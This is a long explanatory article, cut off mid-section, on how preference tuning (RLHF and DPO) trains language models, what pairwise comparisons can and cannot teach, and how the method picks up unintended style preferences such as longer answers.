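# What Preference Tuning Can and Cannot Teach a Language Model

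## How preference tuning works

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A person, or another model acting as judge, marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Each preference pair in the training data consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Training shifts the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Developers of chat assistants adopted the method largely because people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a good one.

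Researchers first used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, and later to train models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the method widely known with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to do what users asked. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much simpler procedure, known as DPO, that achieves the same kind of result. Most current practice builds on one of these two papers.

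### Probabilities over answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Researchers usually write the probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$ as $\pi(y \mid x)$ and call $\pi$ a policy. Every stage of training changes these probabilities.

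The explanation uses one invented example throughout. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model answers Sydney with probability 0.5, Melbourne with 0.3 and Canberra, the correct answer, with 0.2. Each city stands for every wording of that answer.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. It uses trillions of tokens of text to train the model to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model learns most of its information about the world at this stage, along with a good deal that is false or merely common in the text.

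In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone supplies an example answer for each prompt, and training raises the probability of that answer. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the loss, which training reduces, as $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$. If the supplied answer is Canberra and its initial probability is 0.2, the loss starts at $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$ and falls as Canberra becomes more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage, and contractors wrote the example answers.

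Preference tuning normally follows SFT. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes the training stages by their targets, which are the observed token in pretraining, a curated answer in SFT, and a ranking of candidates in preference tuning. Candidates can be ranked without anyone writing down the right answer.

### From a comparison to a score

To build a pair, a developer samples two answers from the model. Two independent draws from the Australia model name the same city 38% of the time. Of the pairs that name different cities, 48% are Sydney and Melbourne, so a pair without Canberra is not unusual. If the rater sees that pair and picks Sydney, the record holds the prompt $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ (Sydney) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (Melbourne), where $w$ and $l$ stand for "win" and "lose".

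Projects collect preference pairs in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine answers at a time. Every two answers in a ranking form a pair, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. Many recent projects use a model as the judge. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe building a fixed set of pairs for a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. They collected answers from 24 models of very different sizes, and a judge model rated each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the highest average became the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest became the rejected answer. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe forming pairs without a judge at this step for the reasoning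 version of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, relying on the difference in ability to make the chosen answer better.

Raters disagree, so a training method needs some account of how preferences come out as probabilities. (The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.) Both InstructGPT and DPO rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer has a score and that only the difference between two scores matters:

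$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ for prompt $x$. The function $r$ scores an answer, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, so the scores have no natural zero.

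### Training through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the route that Ouyang and colleagues took, makes the score explicit. They started from the fine-tuned model, removed its last layer, which produces token probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. This is the reward model. Its loss on one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

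where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. If the reward model scores Sydney and Melbourne equally, the loss is 0.69. Once Sydney leads by two points the loss is down to 0.13. Thousands of such pairs teach the reward model to predict which answers raters like, including answers to prompts that no rater has seen.

Next, the language model itself learns to produce answers with high scores. It receives a prompt and generates an answer, the reward model scores that answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in the case of InstructGPT) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Raters take no part in this step. The objective is

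$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the model's answers to them. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference tuning, normally the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the answers that the model in training gives. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized. For instance, if training has raised the probability of "Sydney" from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty lowers the reward for each answer of "Sydney" by $\beta \ln 1.6$, or about $0.47\beta$.

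The penalty is useful because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. If a language model's answers become different enough from these, it will produce strange text that scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps some variety in the answers, which training for reward alone could reduce to a single answer.

### The optimum, and the shortcut to it

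The objective above has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. In words, the tuned probability of an answer is proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$. The proof takes one line of algebra. Substituting this $\pi^*$ into the objective for a single prompt turns it into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the model in training, and the second is at its best, zero, when $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$.

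In the formula, a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. The reference model's odds of Sydney against Melbourne are 5 to 3, or about 1.7 to 1. If Sydney's reward is one point higher than Melbourne's, the optimum with $\beta = 1$ multiplies those odds by $e$, to about 4.5 to 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ they become about 12 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ about 37,000 to 1. When $\beta$ is small, then, even a modest difference in reward can override the reference model almost entirely.

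Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless for ordinary text. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the Bradley-Terry model makes the sum unnecessary. Solving the formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. What remains contains only the probabilities of the two answers in the pair, and those are easy to compute. Putting them into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the scores yields the DPO loss for one pair:

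$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and, in its original form, no sampling during training. The implied score of an answer is computed from the language model itself as $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where the symbols are as before.

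For the Australia pair, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are identical at the start, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. If an update moves five percentage points of probability from Melbourne to Sydney, the ratio for Sydney becomes $0.55/0.5 = 1.1$ and the ratio for Melbourne becomes $0.25/0.3 \approx 0.83$. With $\beta = 1$, the loss drops to 0.564. With $\beta = 0.1$, it drops only to 0.679, so moving more probability to Sydney can still reduce it a good deal.

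Each update pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer and pushes down that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by a weight, which is $\sigma$ applied to the rejected answer's implied score minus the chosen answer's. The weight is 0.5 at the start, rises towards 1 for pairs the model has in the wrong order, and shrinks towards 0 for pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

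DPO's loss includes the reference model, so it rewards movement relative to that starting point. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO compares the ratios of each answer's new probability to its reference probability, not the raw probabilities. If the rater had picked Melbourne, a model that raised the probability of Melbourne from 0.3 to 0.35 and lowered that of Sydney from 0.5 to 0.45 would count as ordering the pair correctly, though it would still say Sydney more often.

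Xu and colleagues use two forms of DPO. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. In online DPO, the current model generates several new answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the model trains immediately on the best and worst. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 for online DPO and 25 for offline DPO, but these values are on different scales because their offline loss divides each answer's log-probability by its length.

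### Its place among the stages today

Preference tuning was the last stage of InstructGPT's training. Recipes now differ, mainly because of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking it against a known solution or a test. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recent projects on reasoning models had left out preference tuning because developers saw it chiefly as a way to match human values. They restored it for Olmo 3, between SFT and the verifiable-reward stage, to improve reasoning. Apertus 1.5 was trained with SFT, then verifiable rewards, then DPO, and its smaller model went through a short final stage to align it with a published charter of values.

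Reward models are also still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that trains against an openly available reward model instead of using offline DPO, so that the scores apply to the model's own current answers. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that RLHF was skipped because a program could check the answer to every prompt in the training set, and a learned reward model would only have added noise. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on this kind of training, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment.

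### Style, choice and missing facts

"Taste" covers more than one kind of lesson, and the rest of the discussion depends on keeping them apart.

A developer may want to change the style of a model's answers, meaning their length, format or tone, without changing the factual content. The answers in the pair "Sydney." and "The capital of Australia is Sydney." differ only in style, since both name the same wrong city.

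The developer may also want to change which of its possible answers the model chooses. Rafailov and colleagues describe the purpose of preference tuning largely as selecting the desired behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. For example, they want a model to be aware of a misconception that half of all people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

Now suppose a second model's pretraining text never mentioned Canberra. This model's problem is stored knowledge, meaning the facts encoded in its parameters, whether or not it states them. A model that has stored the fact but fails to state it has a problem of access. The Australia model seems to have an access problem, although a probability of 0.2 does not prove that it has stored the fact, since it could be guessing among large Australian cities. Either way, it can already produce the right answer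 one time in five, so it needs to learn to choose that answer. The rater's pair, however, contains only Sydney and Melbourne.

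## What a comparison records and what it leaves out

Two raters compare "Sydney" and "Melbourne" as answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?", and both prefer "Sydney". One may believe that Sydney is the capital. The other may know that both answers are wrong and pick Sydney because it is the larger city. Both choices produce the same record, and a training method receives only that record.

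### The missing zero point

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the probability that one answer is preferred to another. Comparisons therefore can't reveal that constant, however many we collect, and it may differ from prompt to prompt.

For example, if the question is what the capital of Australia is and raters choose "Sydney" over "Melbourne" 73% of the time, Sydney's score is one point higher. The scores could be 5 and 4, or −4 and −5. The same scores would fit if raters chose "The capital of Australia is Canberra." over "Canberra." 73% of the time, even though both of those answers are correct. The raters' choices alone don't show whether both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong.

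Statisticians usually set the constant by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, requires the scores to add up to zero. Under that rule, Sydney gets 0.5 and Melbourne gets −0.5. The full sentence about Canberra gets 0.5, and the bare "Canberra." gets −0.5. A positive score means only that an answer is better than the average of the answers it was compared with, so a correct answer can have a negative score.

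Comparing answers to different prompts would solve part of the problem, and the theory allows it, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out. If raters compared answers about Australia with answers about the Suez Canal, the scores for both prompts would lie on one scale. That scale would still lack a zero, since adding ten points to every score would not change any comparison. Setting a zero requires a reference point outside the answers, and *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) uses the option of rejecting them all. A positive score then means that people would rather accept the answer than reject it.

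The missing constant matters when developers use reward models to select training data. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on a dataset of four answers per prompt, each with a human rating for helpfulness from 0 to 4. One version learned only the differences between ratings within a prompt, and another also learned each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the differences-only version ordered 76.1% of pairs correctly, against 75.3% for the other. But when the researchers used each version to select the top 30% of answers across all prompts, the differences-only version's selections had an average rating 0.118 points lower.

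However, a trained reward model's scores are not completely arbitrary from one prompt to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took six published reward models, three of them trained on pairs, and subtracted from each answer's score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This kept the order within every prompt, yet the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The subtracted averages must have held useful information, even in models whose training loss ignores them, probably because one network scores all prompts and gives similar text similar scores. The ratings measured helpfulness, so the result does not show that such scores separate true answers from false ones. Zhao advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects on later training, and not to read its raw score as an absolute measure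 of quality.

### Agreement on order

Developers prefer comparisons to ratings on a fixed scale, even though ratings have a reference point, because people use the same scale differently. A strict rater's 3 can mean the same as a generous rater's 4, although both would put two answers in the same order.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the difference under unusually well-matched conditions. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Five experts judged each of the three categories of painting. Every expert both rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and calculated Kendall's $W$, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. $W$ was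 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage persisted when the researchers equalized the number of judgments.

They still needed the ratings, and used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors. They converted the comparisons to the 1-to-5 scale by two statistical methods, whose scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 points without them.

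This is good evidence that people order things more consistently than they grade them, at least in matters of taste. But consistent judgments aren't necessarily accurate, and five raters can all agree that Sydney is a better answer than Melbourne. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. They are judgments people make under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry.

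### One bit per choice

A forced choice between two answers has two possible outcomes, so it can convey at most one bit, the information in the toss of a fair coin. If a learner expects the rater to choose Sydney with probability $p$, the average information in the choice is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The expected information from one comparison is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to 0 when the learner is certain of the outcome in advance. Singling out one of $N$ equally likely answers takes $\log_2 N$ bits. For 20 candidate cities that is about 4.3 bits, so even perfect raters would have to make at least five comparisons.

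Noise increases the number of comparisons needed. If the better answer leads by one point, it wins 73% of the time, and a single choice carries only about 0.16 bits about which answer is better. A written example can carry much more. The Australia model assigns Canberra a probability of 0.2, so an example answer that names Canberra provides $-\log_2 0.2$, or about 2.3 bits.

The one-bit limit applies to the rater's mark, not to the text of the answers. In the Olmo 3 recipe, a larger model wrote the chosen answers, which may well have contained facts that the model being trained lacked. But when the model being trained writes both answers itself, the mark is the only information that comes from outside it.

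A developer must pick pairs whose outcome divides the remaining possibilities about evenly to get close to a full bit from every choice. Developers usually select pairs more mechanically, according to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026). They generate a few answers to each prompt and have raters compare one pair or every pair. The paper proves that the selection of pairs limits how good the tuned model can be for a given number of labels, because different pairs provide information about different aspects of the reward.

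### Capitals and dates

Some choices between wrong answers can reveal more about the right answer than others. Suppose a learner already knows that the capital of Australia is neither Sydney nor Melbourne, which leaves Canberra, Perth, Adelaide and Hobart. A rater who prefers Sydney to Melbourne because it is larger would do so whichever of the four was the capital. The choice is equally probable in all four cases, so by Bayes' theorem it does not change the probability the learner gives to each city.

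A learner that does not know both answers are wrong can end up worse off. Suppose it starts from the Australia model's probabilities for the three cities. It assumes that the rater knows the capital, picks it if it is in the pair, and otherwise tosses a coin. When the rater picks Sydney, the learner rules out Melbourne. Its probability for Sydney rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and its probability for Canberra slips from 0.2 to 0.17. This reasoning is correct given the assumptions, and it leads away from the truth. (Preference tuning changes probabilities by a different rule, with effects on Canberra that need a separate explanation.)

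A comparison can reveal more when the answer is a date, because one wrong date can be closer to the truth than another. Suppose a model gives 1859 and 1871 as the year the Suez Canal opened, and the rater knows it was 1869 and prefers the closer answer. The rater picks 1871. Anyone who knows how the rater chooses can conclude that the canal opened after 1865, the midpoint of the two answers.

More pairs of wrong dates can narrow the range further. If the learner starts with the 40 years from 1850 to 1889, the same rater's choices have these effects:

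| Answers in the pair | Rater's choice | Conclusion | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1859 and 1871 | 1871 | 1866 or later | 24 |
| 1872 and 1883 | 1872 | 1877 or earlier | 12 |
| 1866 and 1877 | 1866 | 1871 or earlier | 6 |
| 1867 and 1870 | 1870 | 1869 or later | 3 |

Only 1869, 1870 and 1871 are left after four comparisons, although none of the eight answers was correct.

The inference depends on how the rater chooses. Work on the canal began in 1859, and a rater who half remembers that date would choose 1859 over 1871. The same inference would then wrongly put the opening before 1865. The table would also fail for a rater who knew the right year but chose the answer with the more pleasant wording. With capitals, on the other hand, a rater could grade wrong answers by their distance from the right city. Sydney is closer to Canberra than Melbourne is, so this rater's choice would rule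 out a large part of the map, but few people would judge the answers that way.

A comparison between two wrong answers teaches a model about the truth only if one answer is closer to the truth than the other and the rater prefers the closer one. The first condition often holds for estimates, dates, and long answers that are partly correct, but often fails for names and yes-or-no answers.

### What a forced choice hides

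A rater who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra might prefer to choose neither answer. If the form does not allow this, the data will not include the objection.

In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) model each response as a preference for one answer, a preference for the other, or neither, and assume that a rater with no preference tosses a coin when forced to choose. They prove that, under this model, anonymous forced choices reveal only the average direction of preference. An even split between Sydney and Melbourne could mean that every rater is unsure and would answer differently on another day, that half firmly believe in Sydney and half in Melbourne, or that all of them think both answers are wrong. Even if 70% chose Sydney, 60% of the raters may have wanted to answer "neither", since half of that group would choose Sydney by chance and the remaining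 40% of raters could all prefer it.

Asking the same people twice helps to separate these cases, because raters with firm beliefs repeat their answers, while unsure raters often contradict themselves. But raters who reject both answers and choose at random also contradict themselves, so only an explicit "neither" option reveals that case. Saravanan and colleagues tested these results only on synthetic data. They also made the generous assumption that raters who reject both answers pick each with equal probability. People who reject both cities may well pick the more famous one every time, and the data would then show a strong preference for Sydney.

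Some projects do provide the option. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which describes a dataset of human comparisons, let annotators mark both responses as invalid, for example when neither provides a correct answer. The guidelines reserve this for egregious cases, so annotators must still choose when both responses could be better but neither has a critical error.

Forced choices also hide indecision about values. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish conflict, where a person has strong reasons for both options, from indifference, where the person has hardly any reason for either. They examined 20 interviews from an earlier study in which people decided who should receive a donated kidney. Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one sign of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, and eight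 did so on at least two of their three decisions.

Flanigan and Si then simulated a learner that infers how much weight a person gives to each of five considerations. When undecided people were forced to choose, and did so by coin toss, by their most important consideration or by similarity to themselves, the error in the learned weights reached 14% to 24% of its maximum. Decisions based on those weights were still good on average, losing at most 2.6% of the available benefit, but in the worst case they lost 17% to 39%. Learning was considerably faster when people could report indecision. With a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions.

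These simulations assume that people report indecision honestly, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report it too often to save effort. The learner also picked its own questions, which may have increased the benefit. Still, the findings count against discarding comparisons that people find hard, because a learner that did so made larger errors than one that used the reports of indecision.

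### Preferences that no scores can fit

A training method may infer less from the choices than an ideal learner could. None of the four pairs of Suez dates contains 1869, so neither the DPO loss nor the reward-model loss has a term for it. A reward model could fit all four choices perfectly and still give its highest score to 1870. The score for 1869 depends on what the network has learned about how years relate to one another.

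The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the odds of different comparisons multiply, which may not hold for real raters. In an example from Zhang and Ranganath (2025), *Preference learning made easy*, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, so the odds are 1.5 and about 2.33. Their product is 3.5, so under the model A must beat C with probability 0.778.

The majority preferences of a group of raters can even form a circle. Suppose three answers describe the history of the Suez Canal, one briefly, one in detail and one with jokes. Two thirds of raters prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two thirds prefer the detailed answer to the humorous one, and two thirds prefer the humorous answer to the brief one. This can happen when the raters split into three equal groups, each with a different but consistent ranking. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce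 all three majorities.

For each pair of answers that raters compared, the data determine the probability that one beats the other. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that Bradley-Terry training looks for scores whose predicted probabilities are as close as possible to these, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by its share of the comparisons. If scores that fit exactly exist, training with unlimited data finds them. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developer collected most often.

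In the circle of preferences, the choice of which pairs to compare can change which answer ranks first, even when the raters' opinions stay the same. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the three answers equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for every comparison. If nearly all the comparisons are between the brief and the detailed answer, the brief answer gets the highest score, the detailed one the lowest, and the humorous one a score halfway between. If nearly all are between the detailed and the humorous answer, the detailed one gets the highest score.

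Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of collecting data that guarantees a fit. If one source generates the chosen answers and another independently generates the rejected ones, suitable scores always exist, and the score of an answer is

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the two sources give that answer. Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's, as in the Olmo 3 recipe, meets this condition provided that no later filtering links the two answers. The formula makes clear what such pairs teach. An answer scores well if the strong model gives it relatively more often than the weak model does. If the strong model says Canberra with probability 0.9 and the weak model with 0.2, Canberra gets a score of 1.5. By the same formula, a popular misconception gets a positive score if the strong model repeats it more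 often than the weak one.

### Models that cannot fit the scores

DPO adds a difficulty because it represents scores through the language model's own probabilities. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that training can set the probability of each answer separately. A real language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so changing the probability of one answer usually changes the probabilities of others.

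Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that this can reverse an ordering even when the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and the data are unlimited. Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Because the zero point is free, rewards of 1, 2 and 0 describe the same preferences. The model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and the probabilities of the three answers are

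$$\frac{e^{\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{e^{-\theta}}{Z}, \qquad \frac{1}{Z}, \qquad Z = 1 + e^{\theta} + e^{-\theta}$$

At the start, $\theta = 0$ and each answer has probability 1/3. Raising $\theta$ makes the first answer more probable and the second less so. The model cannot raise both relative to the third.

If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, raters prefer the first, whose reward is one point higher. DPO can match this difference only by raising $\theta$, and with $\beta = 1$ it stops at about $\theta = 1$. The three answers then have probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Training has made the best answer, the second, unlikely even though raters almost never rejected it. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the average reward has fallen from 1 to about 0.85. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the first and second answers, $\theta$ falls to about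 −0.5, the best answer's probability rises to 0.51, and the average reward rises to about 1.2.

Gopalan and colleagues point out that training through an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward here, because that method optimizes the reward of the model's own answers, while DPO only fits the comparisons in the dataset. In a related criticism, Zhang and Ranganath prove that, without further assumptions, the only measure of a model that preference data can support is a form of win rate, which is how often its answers beat a competitor's. A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, because an update can improve how the model ranks the answers in the recorded pairs while moving probability to worse answers that appear in none of them.

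The one-parameter example proves only that such reversals are possible, and real language models have billions of parameters. Gopalan and colleagues also tested whether DPO misses usable information in a model of realistic size. They devised a variant, AuxDPO, that adds a separately adjustable correction to each answer's score during training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with each method on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preference pairs, and tested both versions on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. Both versions were trained on the same pairs, so the difference suggests that ordinary DPO left much of the useful information in them unused, although it does not establish that the narrowness of the model class was the reason.

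## Why comparisons teach style and choice well

A single comparison provides at most one bit of information, so preference tuning most readily teaches patterns that recur across many comparisons. If the chosen answers in a dataset are usually the longer ones, pairs on every subject teach the model to write longer answers. Only a handful of pairs, if any, concern a particular fact such as the capital of Australia.

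### The first gradient step

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive this effect in a simplified model. They describe each answer by a list of features $\phi(x, y)$, such as its length, its number of bullet points or its correctness. The model gives every feature a weight, and the probability of an answer is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \phi(x, y))$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights. The DPO loss for one pair is then

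$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\, \tilde{\theta}^\top \Delta\phi\big)$$

where $\Delta\phi$ is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and $\tilde{\theta}$ is the change in the weights since training began. This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is which answer won.

At the start of training, DPO scales the update from every pair by the same factor, 0.5. The average gradient is therefore

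$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi]$$

The first step changes each feature's weight in proportion to how much that feature differs, on average, between chosen and rejected answers, whether or not raters cared about it.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs. The chosen answer is a full sentence in 60% of them and the rejected answer is one in 40%, so the average difference is 0.2. In three pairs, the chosen answer names Canberra as the capital and the rejected answer names another city. The average difference for naming Canberra is therefore 0.0003, and the first step pushes about 670 times harder towards full sentences than towards Canberra. The weight for Canberra would eventually catch up, because no pair pushes it down, but developers usually stop after a few passes through the data.

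### Whether the push lasts

A feature that gains weight in the first step may lose it later. While score differences are small, training settles where

$$\Sigma\, \tilde{\theta} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\, \Delta\phi^\top]$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ records how differences in one feature go along with differences in another. Take just two features, quality and length, measured so that the average squared difference in each is 1. Better answers tend to be longer, so let the average product of the two differences be 0.5. If chosen answers lead by 0.4 in quality and $\beta = 1$, the final weights depend on the lead in length:

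| Average lead in length | Final weight on quality | Final weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

In the middle row, chosen answers are longer only because they are better. Training rewards length at first, then stops once quality explains the choices. In the last row, chosen answers are longer than their quality accounts for, so the trained model still favors longer answers. In the first row, chosen answers are better but no longer than rejected ones, so the model learns to penalize length.

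Moya and colleagues prove that an irrelevant feature generally keeps some weight if its average differs between chosen and rejected answers, or if its differences correlate with those of a relevant feature. The middle row is an exception, but only if the model measures quality as exactly as it measures length. A model that can only estimate quality will keep using length as a clue to it.

More data of the same kind does not help, because the averages stay the same. Relying on length does no harm while the relation between length and quality holds, but it lowers accuracy when that relation weakens or reverses.

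### A direction without a destination

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) show in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* how strongly DPO can amplify a style feature. They started with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whose answers to their test prompts averaged 5.9 sections with bold headings. They then trained copies of it with either SFT or DPO on answers with fixed numbers of sections.

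| Training | Sections in chosen answer | Sections in rejected answer | Average sections after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | – | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on three-section answers lowered the model's section count towards three. DPO on pairs where a three-section answer was preferred to a two-section one raised the count to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading, although no answer in those pairs had more than three sections. The last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO, since the count fell when the researchers reversed the pairs and barely changed when both answers had three sections.

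A preference pair shows which way the model should change, but not how far, because it doesn't give the model an example to imitate as SFT does. In these pairs the answer with more sections always won, so the loss kept falling as the model became more likely to add sections. Pairs in which an answer with six sections beat one with twenty could have set a limit. Geng and colleagues then used the same principle to improve general ability with pairs of weak answers.

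### Length

A preference for longer answers is the best-documented unwanted lesson. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that the DPO gradient favours verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer. The loss can add to this effect because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so many small increases in a long answer can add up to a large implied score. Some versions of DPO therefore divide the sum by the number of tokens.

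*BA-DPO* (2026) measures the effect on MultiPref, a dataset of human annotators' choices. DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by an average of 96 tokens, and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 68. Part of that increase may be an improvement, since longer answers are sometimes better. A correction called R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of the extra tokens, but the corrected models preferred the shorter answer in new pairs.

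Reward models can overshoot in the same way. *One Bias After Another* (2026) rewrote answers to school mathematics questions to be shorter or longer while keeping them correct. An older reward model scored the verbose versions higher, and some of the best recent ones scored them lower.

A check on the training data can also miss the length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Park and colleagues that DPO's implied scores correlate only weakly with length on the preference data, but substantially on answers the tuned model generates.

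### Features that identify the writer

The Olmo 3 recipe takes every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from a smaller one. Any habit in which the two models differ then helps to predict the winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how much it helps. If the chosen model's answers show some feature with probability $p_c$ and the rejected model's with probability $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone picks the chosen answer with accuracy

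$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

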